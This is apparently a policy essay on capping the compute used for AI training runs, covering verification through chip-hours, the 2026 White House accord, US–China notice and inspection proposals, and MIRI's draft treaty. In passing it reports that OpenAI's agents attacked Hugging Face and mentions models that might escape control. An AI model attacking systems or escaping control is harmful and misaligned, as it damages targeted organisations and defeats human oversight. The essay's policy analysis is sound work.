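For the 370,000 hours in the Commission's example, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even with perfect use of every chip. An inspector could therefore conclude, without looking at the model, that the customer could not have reached 10^25 FLOP on those chips.

| Cap in FLOP | H100-hours below which a run cannot exceed the cap | H100-hours at which a typical run reaches it |
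|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 140,000 | 700,000 |
| 10^25 | 1.4 million | 7 million |
| 10^26 | 14 million | 70 million |
| 10^27 | 140 million | 700 million |

The last column assumes 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. Its figures are five times those in the middle column, and between the two the provider can't tell whether a customer has crossed the limit. A company that rented 3 million H100-hours might have trained a model with less than half of 10^25 FLOP, trained one above the limit at 8-bit precision, or trained nothing and answered users' requests. The provider can therefore use chip-hours to rule out a violation by a small customer but not to prove one by a large customer.

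Bills also can't show that a customer with several providers stayed under a cap unless someone adds up the hours. Three bills for a million H100-hours each would individually look consistent with a cap of 10^25 FLOP, but together the chips could have performed more than twice that number. Developers such as Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, so no separate provider would keep an independent record.

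### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

AI companies have also made promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

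None of this limits the size of a training run. The auditors would also lack a common standard at first, because the accord leaves each company to find its own auditors and does not set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

Most of the large cloud providers did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came to the meeting but did not sign. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from Microsoft, and Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon. So even if the six signatories later agreed to limit training, Microsoft and Amazon, which have useful records of their chip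 use, would not have made any commitment.

Leading laboratories have separately offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who watched a training run day to day could learn much more about its size than a cloud provider could from a bill. How useful this would be for a compute cap would depend on whether the evaluator could see all the company's computing, including at data centers abroad, and report to someone outside the company. A company that admits an evaluator voluntarily can usually also end the arrangement when it chooses.

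Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it and no other government can invoke it. If OpenAI abandoned the accord's controls, China could not accuse the United States of breaking a promise, because the accord contains none to China. Under a treaty, the US government would have to answer for OpenAI's conduct even if the company had never agreed to the treaty's limit.

A company's promise has some advantages over a government's. The people who make it can stop the training run themselves, without a new law or a judge. It can cover all of the company's work, wherever it rents chips, while a territorial treaty might miss work abroad. It can also take effect at once, whereas international inspections of American chemical plants began about three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force.

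However, a voluntary limit would be hardest on the companies that followed it. Each would have to trust that its competitors were also holding back, and none has a right to inspect another. Competitors that agree to limit what they develop may also face antitrust claims. A government could solve both problems by making the limit compulsory, but then it would need the legal powers that a voluntary limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

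### A forbidden run in Texas

Suppose the United States had agreed to cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI planned a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on Oracle's chips in Abilene. If OpenAI intended to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing the run's size, but it would have no comparable duty to notify the US government. The US government could therefore learn of the run after the Commission did, even though the United States would be responsible for complying with the cap.

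The Commission could fine OpenAI for failing to notify it and might later keep the model off the European market, but it could not close the data center in Texas. California could ask whether OpenAI had followed its published safety plan, but California law sets no upper limit on training. Oracle would know how many chips OpenAI had used and for how long, but no general rule would require Oracle to tell anyone.

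Congress could fill much of this gap by copying existing or drafted measures. A law could require advance notice, as the EU does, and a national authority could combine reports from different companies, as in the chemical convention. The authority could also add up all the chip-hours that went to one ultimate owner, as the 2025 chip rule would have done for chip orders. The law could require cloud providers to be able to shut down a customer's computing, as California's vetoed bill would have.

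A requirement to check total training compute would be harder to write into law. Oracle's records could show that OpenAI had rented enough chip-hours to exceed the cap, but OpenAI could answer that it had used most of them for experiments and inference. A federal inspector would then need the company's detailed internal logs, and a foreign government would have to decide whether to believe the inspector's findings.

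## A US–China limit on training runs: how alike are the two sides?

China's government would have more reason than any other foreign government to doubt an American inspector's findings. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so an agreement between them is the closest match in AI to the 1974 treaty between two nuclear superpowers. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, describes an agreement that would require each side to give notice of its largest training runs but not to limit its training.

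### Advance notice instead of a cap

Daley's agreement sets a threshold in operations. A training run above it on covered chips would need an advance declaration and monitoring, and a run without them would be forbidden. The system would work as follows:

1. Each state passes laws that bind its AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters.
2. These companies keep records of chip use in a form that reveals any tampering.
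3. A technical secretariat, which the two governments run together, receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for access under agreed rules.
5. The parties apply consequences that they settled in advance.

Warning of a training run doesn't cap compute, since a declared run could be any size. Daley calls warning a weaker bargain, but thinks it could still reduce the harm caused by surprise. Both governments might want it if they expected to keep developing AI and neither thought a small, temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly. But if a large enough lead would give one country a decisive and lasting advantage, the leader would have little reason to warn its rival. Daley assumes that the two sides share an interest in warning and doesn't claim to have shown it.

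The parties could turn this agreement into a compute cap by adding a second threshold, above which even a declared run would be illegal. The secretariat could use the same records to check compliance. But the side with more chips would have to give up training runs that only it could carry out, so it would need a stronger reason to join.

Daley limits his example to two states for clarity, but he warns that a real system would depend on other states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training capacity. An agreement limited to American and Chinese territory would not cover any training that ByteDance did in Malaysia, for example. In November 2026 Trump said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such a policy could keep more American training at home, but it might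 not affect ByteDance's chips in Malaysia, because the company that operates them was founded in Singapore.

### Two unequal AI industries

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners have about 14.3 million H100-equivalents, while companies based in China have 1.12 million. That ratio of almost 13 to 1 is a much larger gap than the one between the two nuclear superpowers, though smuggled and rented chips may make the real gap smaller.

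The United States also has better access to new chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under license is the H200, which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called second-tier. In November he said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply, The Straits Times reported. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind". He has an interest in presenting American export controls as a success, but few orders for a chip better than China's own suggest that Beijing cares more about independence than about having the fastest hardware now.

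If China broke an agreement, Washington could threaten to stop selling it chips, but the threat would be weaker if China were already buying few of them. Trump has said he would accept selling none, though he also pointed out that China would then make its own. The secretariat would need production figures from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, because sales records from Nvidia would cover a shrinking part of China's supply.

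American officials also believe that their country's models are ahead. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep that lead as a defense against Chinese models that he says attackers are using. The prospects for an agreement depend more on how long the lead will last than on how large it is today. If Washington expects China to catch up soon, it might accept limits on both sides while it still has something to offer, but it has a reason to wait if it expects the lead to grow.

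Beijing can privately tell a company to stop a training run, while the US government has no general law limiting the size of one. China could therefore comply faster, but it could also use the same control to secretly order a company to continue and hide the evidence. An American president would find this harder, because employees can talk to reporters and companies can challenge orders in court.

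Chinese companies have made more of their leading models available for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones. Open models can be good enough for demanding work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defense. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

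Open release would help verification because foreign analysts could count a model's parameters without visiting its developer, though they would still need to know how much data the company had used. But it would also make a two-state cap easier to get around. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and a Chinese company publishes a model that took 9 × 10^24. A company in Brazil downloads it and adds 2 × 10^24 of post-training. The resulting model is a tenth over the cap, but the training that took it over the cap happened outside China and the United States.

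Each side can photograph the other's data centers from space, but neither can measure a training run from outside. China can also read American companies' accounts and building plans, which give a good idea of where the chips are. American analysts have fewer such documents for China, so the United States might gain more from an exchange of chip inventories.

### An equal cap on unequal sides

Suppose that side A has a million H100-equivalents, side B has 100,000, and both accept a cap of 10^25 FLOP. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. If side A uses all its chips for training, the number of runs it can complete at the maximum size is

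1,000,000 × 3.08 × 10^21 ÷ 10^25 ≈ 308

and side B can complete about 31.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Largest possible 90-day run without a cap, in FLOP | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Largest legal run, in FLOP | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Maximum-size runs in 90 days | 308 | 31 |
| Time for one such run using every chip | 7 hours | 70 hours |

The times in the last row are theoretical, because a developer could not spread so short a run efficiently over a million chips.

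An equal cap restricts the stronger side more. Without it, side A could use ten times as many operations on a single model as side B, but the cap holds both to the same maximum. To comply, side A has to keep its largest run 308 times smaller than its chips would allow, and side B 31 times smaller.

But side A can still train ten times as many models. It could match side B's runs and still have about 277 left to try other data or training methods. One failed run would use up about 3 percent of side B's computing for the period, but only about 0.3 percent of side A's. If the extra attempts lead side A to better algorithms, it will get more capable models from the same 10^25 FLOP, and side B may fall behind again without either side breaking the rule.

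Side A would also have ten times as many chips for inference, so it could serve more users or run more copies of a model at once. Daley points out that some models can gain new capabilities without another training run by doing more computation while answering. A cap on training would not restrict this extra computation.

The 1974 treaty did not limit the number of tests either, but this mattered less because the superpowers tested at similar rates. The US and China have a 13-to-1 difference in chips, so the number of training runs could matter as much as the size of the largest one.

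A higher cap of 10^27 FLOP would at first restrict mainly side A, which could complete three runs of that size in 90 days. Side B would need almost ten months for one, so the cap would hardly affect it for some time, and it would see the cap mainly as a restriction on its rival. A lower cap would restrict both sides, but side A would give up much larger runs than side B.

### The secrets in a compliance record

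Even if the two governments agreed on a limit, each would have to let the other check that it was complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarizes, see this requirement as a main reason arms control is rare. The access a state needs to confirm that its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses that the rival's enemies, including the inspecting state, could exploit in a later crisis or war. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to comply.

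The problem is worst when a state can't check from outside and has to send inspectors into places where people do both permitted and forbidden work. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and unlike most civilian buildings, so a state can count silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which may see valuable industrial processes nearby. They argue that limits are harder to verify when a technology is hard to distinguish from its civilian version and closely integrated with ordinary industry.

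Like a missile silo, a large AI data center is a big structure, and its power and cooling equipment is visible. But the chips inside might train a commercial model in the morning and analyze intelligence in the afternoon. To confirm that a training run had stayed under a cap, inspectors might ask how many chips the site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what work they were doing. From the answers, a rival government could also learn how fast the inspected country could assemble computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did military work.

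Replacing inspectors with automatic reports would reduce the intrusion but not end it. Even a series of reports giving only total chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, then store it all until it had better AI systems to analyze it. A state would therefore have to consider what its records might reveal years later.

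Daley argues that this can become a cycle. A government that fears espionage restricts access, so the other side is less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which require more access and make the first government more afraid of espionage. Better monitoring technology can speed up the cycle, because it may reveal secrets as well as violations.

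The nuclear negotiators had a similar argument in early 1963 over a complete test ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political decisions about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' calculations. Daley draws on the arms control historian Nancy Gallagher, who found that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions but does not settle what counts as adequate verification. For a compute cap, governments would have to decide how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability.

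Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate information about compliance from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. The signal-blocking device on the inspectors' cables served this purpose under the 1990 protocol. A cryptographic equivalent might let a chip prove that a training run had stayed below a compute limit without disclosing the model or the data. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that such methods could resist a hostile state.

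He also wants American and Chinese specialists to test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. An international group of seismologists and other scientists spent two decades on similar work before the comprehensive test ban. In that time, AI developers would make many of the results obsolete. The two superpowers went from their joint experiment to the 1990 protocol in less than two years, but they already had decades of seismic records. Companies could begin trials on their own data centers now, without a treaty.

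### Would China gain more and comply less?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They say that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, but their argument about China is in the rest of the article.

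They think China wants arms control partly because it is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, and in the hardware to run them. Slowing everyone else would help China catch up. They also expect that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while Chinese officials would make sure that Chinese companies did not, so the United States would be limiting only itself.

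The equal-cap calculation supports part of the first objection. A cap would stop the leader from training larger models than its rival, and the leader would have more to lose. But China would have to stay under the cap too, and American companies would keep their advantage in experiments and inference. China would gain relative to the United States but might not be able to overtake it. Whether Washington should accept that depends on how dangerous it thinks larger models would be, including its own. Dodge and Hochberg judge the agreement almost entirely by the balance of power between the two states, so they give little weight to a danger that both states might want to avoid.

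Their second objection matters more because a violation could be small. China would need to hide only about 0.3 percent of its companies' chips to break a cap of 10^25 FLOP in secret.

| Cap in FLOP | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Share of Chinese companies' chips | Share of the five largest American owners' chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
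| 10^26 | 32,500 | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 29% | 2.3% |

A secret Chinese run of 10^27 FLOP would use more than a quarter of the country's known chips for three months. Other users would notice the shortage, and outsiders would have a much better chance of finding the site. At every cap, the United States could divert enough chips for a secret run more easily than China could, so China would also have reason to demand close checks. These shares will fall as both countries add chips.

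Dodge and Hochberg cite history to support their distrust. Germany broke the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew but did not act. They also say the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of compliance, while American institutions prevented the United States from cheating. The Soviet Union did run a secret biological weapons program after joining the 1972 ban, which had no inspectors. But the Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a poor example for their case, since both sides appear to have kept to its limit.

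The German example is a better warning, because detection achieved nothing without a willingness to respond. Daley agrees that monitoring must be backed by consequences. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the company has trained and copied the model, nobody can reverse the violation. He therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from extra inspections to loss of market access.

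The two sides disagree more about whether anyone could verify an agreement at all. Dodge and Hochberg say that companies' secrecy about their models makes effective verification impossible. Daley would have monitors watch the chips instead of the models, so a company might not have to reveal its parameters. This approach answers the objection only if the monitors know where the chips are. An unrecorded batch of Huawei chips at a secret site would produce no records for the secretariat to compare.

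Some advocates of cooperation propose starting with something easier than a limit on training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no company or nation could manage AI alone. He suggested starting with rules every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and later a global alert system. This would let the United States and China test verification before either had to give up a large training run. It would not by itself show that they could measure a training run, because checking how people use a model requires different evidence.

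At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. That partly answers the claim that AI companies can never hold back while they have competitors. But a company can make up for a short pause later, and it can decide when to resume. Roytburg also notes that the safety system Amodei and Altman favor, with extensive testing and verification, would be easiest for a few rich companies to comply with.

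Dodge and Hochberg would instead restrict China's access to advanced technology and have the United States develop AI as fast as possible. This requires no trust in China, but it gives the United States no right to inspect Chinese data centers, and the faster both countries move, the less time either has to respond to a surprise. The United States could keep restricting chip sales while agreeing with China to exchange notice of large training runs, although Chinese negotiators might ask for looser controls in return.

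### What the two governments discussed in 2026

When Trump visited China in May, he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York in September. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

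Trump publicly opposed new rules at that point. Before Xi visited the White House on September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

At the summit, the two governments committed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), described these commitments in nearly the same words, though the American statement used the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one used "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round of talks would be in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,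 found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report.

An incident channel would give a government less warning than Daley's agreement, under which it would receive notice before a company began a large run. Through the channel, it might hear only after a model had caused harm or escaped control, and only if the other government chose to report it.

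Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, the center for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, supported the talks but warned that strategic competition could overshadow them unless both governments brought their policies into line with their stated aims. They cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to keep communicating.

On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices in the coming weeks for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods could help a later agreement, since each side would learn how the other decides whether a model is dangerous. But Bessent was talking about what finished models can do, and testing that would not require anyone to count the operations used in training.

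On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. The timing suggests that the US government does not see the talks as a reason to relax its chip controls.

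Bessent announced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions after the talks, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which operations count as "major".

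Trump went further on November 20, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentioned a Fox News report in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations. Trump has also said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, a position that is hard to reconcile with a compute cap.

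By the end of November, neither government had publicly proposed a limit on the size of training runs or advance notice of large ones. They could have discussed either idea privately, and the phrase "joint guardrails" is vague enough to cover both. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

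## A draft worldwide cap led by the United States and China

If Trump and Xi agreed on a compute cap in Miami, developers in other countries could still train models larger than the cap allowed. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted an agreement that would start with the United States and China and then add as many other countries as possible. It is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

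Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty as a precedent for setting a numerical limit on the size of training runs. They say it hindered the development of larger warheads at least somewhat, which is generous, since both superpowers had already tested the large warheads they were planning. But they claim only that a precedent shows governments can agree to such a measure, not that the measure will work. Their cap would also be below the size of training runs developers already do, whereas the 150-kiloton limit hardly restricted existing practice. As precedents for cutting below existing levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty and the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads.

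### How long a halt by one or two countries would last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They cite country comparisons by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

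Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lends some support to the six-month estimate, putting American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But both figures measure the gap while developers in both countries are still advancing. Chinese developers can learn from American models and research, and they would have less to learn from if American companies stopped, so catching up could take longer than six or seven months.

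The estimate of a couple of years is much less certain, partly because Scher and colleagues do not name the developer they expect to come next. A rough calculation shows that it is at least possible. The largest publicly known training run, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite research in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years, an outsider would need a ninth as much:

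5 × 10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP

About 18,000 H100-equivalents could do this in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. The abandoned American quotas of 2025 would have let a middle-group country import nearly three times as many over three years. However, American and Chinese companies have probably contributed much of the improvement in algorithms. If they stopped their research as well, outsiders would have to make the next improvements themselves, and catching up might take many years.

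Other countries would need to join even if these estimates were far off, because Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. A government that wanted only a two-year pause to test safety methods might be satisfied with a deal between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union could ignore other nuclear states for much longer, since one large Chinese test did not threaten their position, but Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

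### The limits on training and chips

The draft has three limits on training and one on unmonitored chips.

| Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in a training run | The run needs approval in advance and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP in a post-training run | Banned |
| 10^24 FLOP in any training run | Banned |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

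The agreement's technical staff could permit larger runs for purposes they considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit is so low partly because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. Developers can use small training runs to predict how well a larger model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do in the real world. MIRI also imagines that the agreement would take effect in one or two years. If algorithms improved threefold a year until then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes up to nine times as much computation today. MIRI calls its limit a gamble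 and expects negotiators to reconsider it.

MIRI acknowledges that a higher limit would be easier to check but gives that advantage little weight. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two main limits, assuming 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their full speed. They also suggest deadlines for governments to register clusters of each size.

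| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Register by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own a cluster that had to be declared. The treaty text sets a stricter deadline than the table, requiring governments to move every cluster above this size into declared facilities within 120 days. That looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't monitor clusters of 16 reliably.

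Better algorithms would make the cap harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, inspectors would have to watch clusters of about five chips after one year and single chips after three. The draft therefore restricts the design of faster AI chips and research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits meaningful. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring large projects this way is conceivable. A few people working on an unusual method with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

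The draft would let people keep using existing models and would only limit their further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues defended this exemption by arguing that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If existing models became able to do so, inspectors would also have to check what people used them for, which is harder than checking for new training. Their argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

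### A training run in Chile

Suppose Chile has joined and a company in Santiago wants to train a Spanish-language model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about half the banned amount. The company has 500 H100s and expects to finish in four weeks. The run would pass 10^22 FLOP on the first day, so it would need approval.

1. Chile has already registered the cluster's location, the type and number of chips, and how they are connected. It updates the register every 90 days.
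2. Before training begins, Chile reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's international staff. It must disclose all the training code and data and estimate the total FLOP. The staff can examine the code and data at the site.
3. Inspectors from the United States and China come to the data center and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing before training may start. Either side can refuse or demand changes.
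4. During training, the international staff may ask for copies of the unfinished model. They can order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.
5. The staff may test the finished model. Other governments cannot have it without the owner's permission.

The inspectors have no deadline, so either country could delay the Chilean run indefinitely by not answering. Chile could complain to the agreement's Executive Council, but at first its only members would be the United States and China.

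After pre-training, the company could do up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training, but it would again need approval to use more than 10^22. The draft does not say that several post-training runs on the same model count together, so the company could split a forbidden run into smaller ones, though the inspectors might notice and refuse approval.

The approval rule would also apply to the two leading powers. An American company in Texas could not start a run of this size without a Chinese inspector's consent. That goes far beyond the 1990 nuclear protocol, which left the host in control of its tests. If China held up American runs without good reason, the United States could do the same to Chinese runs. Chile could not respond in kind because it would have no inspectors in Texas or Shanghai.

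### Two governments with a veto

The Executive Council could admit other members later. It would appoint the head of the technical staff, set the budget and approve challenge inspections. The council would make its decisions by consensus. The technical staff could change the training limits, but any council member could veto the change.

The vetoes could keep the cap too high. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the staff would have to lower the ban from 10^24 to about 10^23 FLOP after two years to hold models at the same level of ability. Either the United States or China could veto this change. Scher and colleagues favor requiring consensus because it makes the rules harder to weaken under short-term pressure. They also expect the restrictions on research to slow the improvements that would make a lower limit necessary. This is only a partial answer, because a veto can stop the limit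 from being raised, but an unchanged limit still allows more capable models as algorithms improve.

A veto could also stop a challenge inspection, which is much harder to block under the chemical convention. The draft requires the council's consensus and makes no exception for sites in a council member's own territory, so China could block an inspection of a suspected site in China, and the United States could do the same at home. Each would still have its own intelligence services and inspectors at the other's declared facilities, but challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites, where those inspectors would be least useful.

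Smaller states would have little influence over the two powers that inspected them. The technical staff would have to pass everything they received to Washington and Beijing, including every member's chip register. The two governments could amend the whole agreement without a vote by anyone else. A state that disliked the new terms could leave, but it would have to give up its large clusters and its chip-making equipment.

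Scher and colleagues reply that this arrangement reflects who has power over AI. They expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, and their draft offers members access to chips and greater security. They recognize that states with large economies or armed forces will join only if it suits their interests, and they leave open who else might get a council seat. France or India would probably ask for one, while Chile would have less to bargain with. Each new council member with a veto would make the limits harder to change.

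### The version with a vote for every member

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website has another version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This version appears to be older, since the book came out in September 2025 and Scher and colleagues cite web pages they consulted in October. The limits on training and the 16-chip threshold are the same in both versions, but different parties make the decisions.

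| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for every member | Yes, in a conference that meets at least once a year | No |
| Executive Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Approval of a monitored run | International agency | American and Chinese inspectors |
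| If nobody answers a request | Approved after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | Not approved |
| Reports on declared runs | Agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation | United States and China receive them |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Amendment | Any member can block it | Council members decide alone |

The older version requires a two-thirds vote only to appoint or recall the agency's head and to allow exceptions for safe uses of AI.

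Scher and colleagues would put the two countries in charge partly because an agreement is easier to adapt if few governments have to approve each change. They also believe that the United States and China would each insist on checking compliance for themselves, whatever an international agency reported. Leaving much of the checking to the two countries would also interfere less with their existing intelligence work.

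The later version is also more precise. It adds the list of approved training methods and counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, to make it harder to train a model secretly across many small sites. It also narrows the research restrictions. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version restricts any improvement to the methods for creating leading models and any research into AI beyond machine learning. The later version restricts only work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification, and it encourages research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

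Chile would be better off under the older version. It could vote on the budget and in elections to the 15-member council, and it might win a two-year seat. It could also appeal to the council if the agency took too long over a training run.

The older version also makes it easier to lower a limit that has become too high. The permanent members have no veto, so eight of the 15 members could lower the cap even if the United States and China both objected. In an emergency, the agency's head could change the cap immediately for 30 days. But these rules make the two leading powers less likely to join. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and Washington would have to let eight other governments decide how large a model those companies could train.

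Some protections for smaller states would not require Washington or Beijing to give up a veto. For example, Scher and colleagues could restore the rule that silence means approval after 30 days. Either country could still refuse a training run, but it would have to do so openly.

### Companies and Taiwan

As in the chemical convention, each member would have to use its own laws to keep every company in its jurisdiction under the limits. Companies would get no vote, but they could keep owning their chips. Large data centers could stay where they were, with monitors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also buy chips, and that the US government could take them, with compensation, under its constitutional power to acquire private property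 for public use.

Permanent inspectors already work in some private American businesses. The US nuclear regulator places two at every commercial nuclear plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals without federal inspectors on site. But these inspectors work for the American government. A data center owner might object more strongly to a Chinese official with access to its code.

The draft controls where chips may go, which reduces the problem posed by companies that work across borders. If Malaysia were a member, it would have to declare the cluster that ByteDance rents there. If it stayed out, members would normally refuse to sell it more AI chips, but the chips already in the country would remain.

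Taiwan could not join the AI agreement as a state, just as it cannot join the chemical convention, so Scher and colleagues propose copying its arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Taiwan could similarly declare that it would follow the AI agreement and accept inspections.

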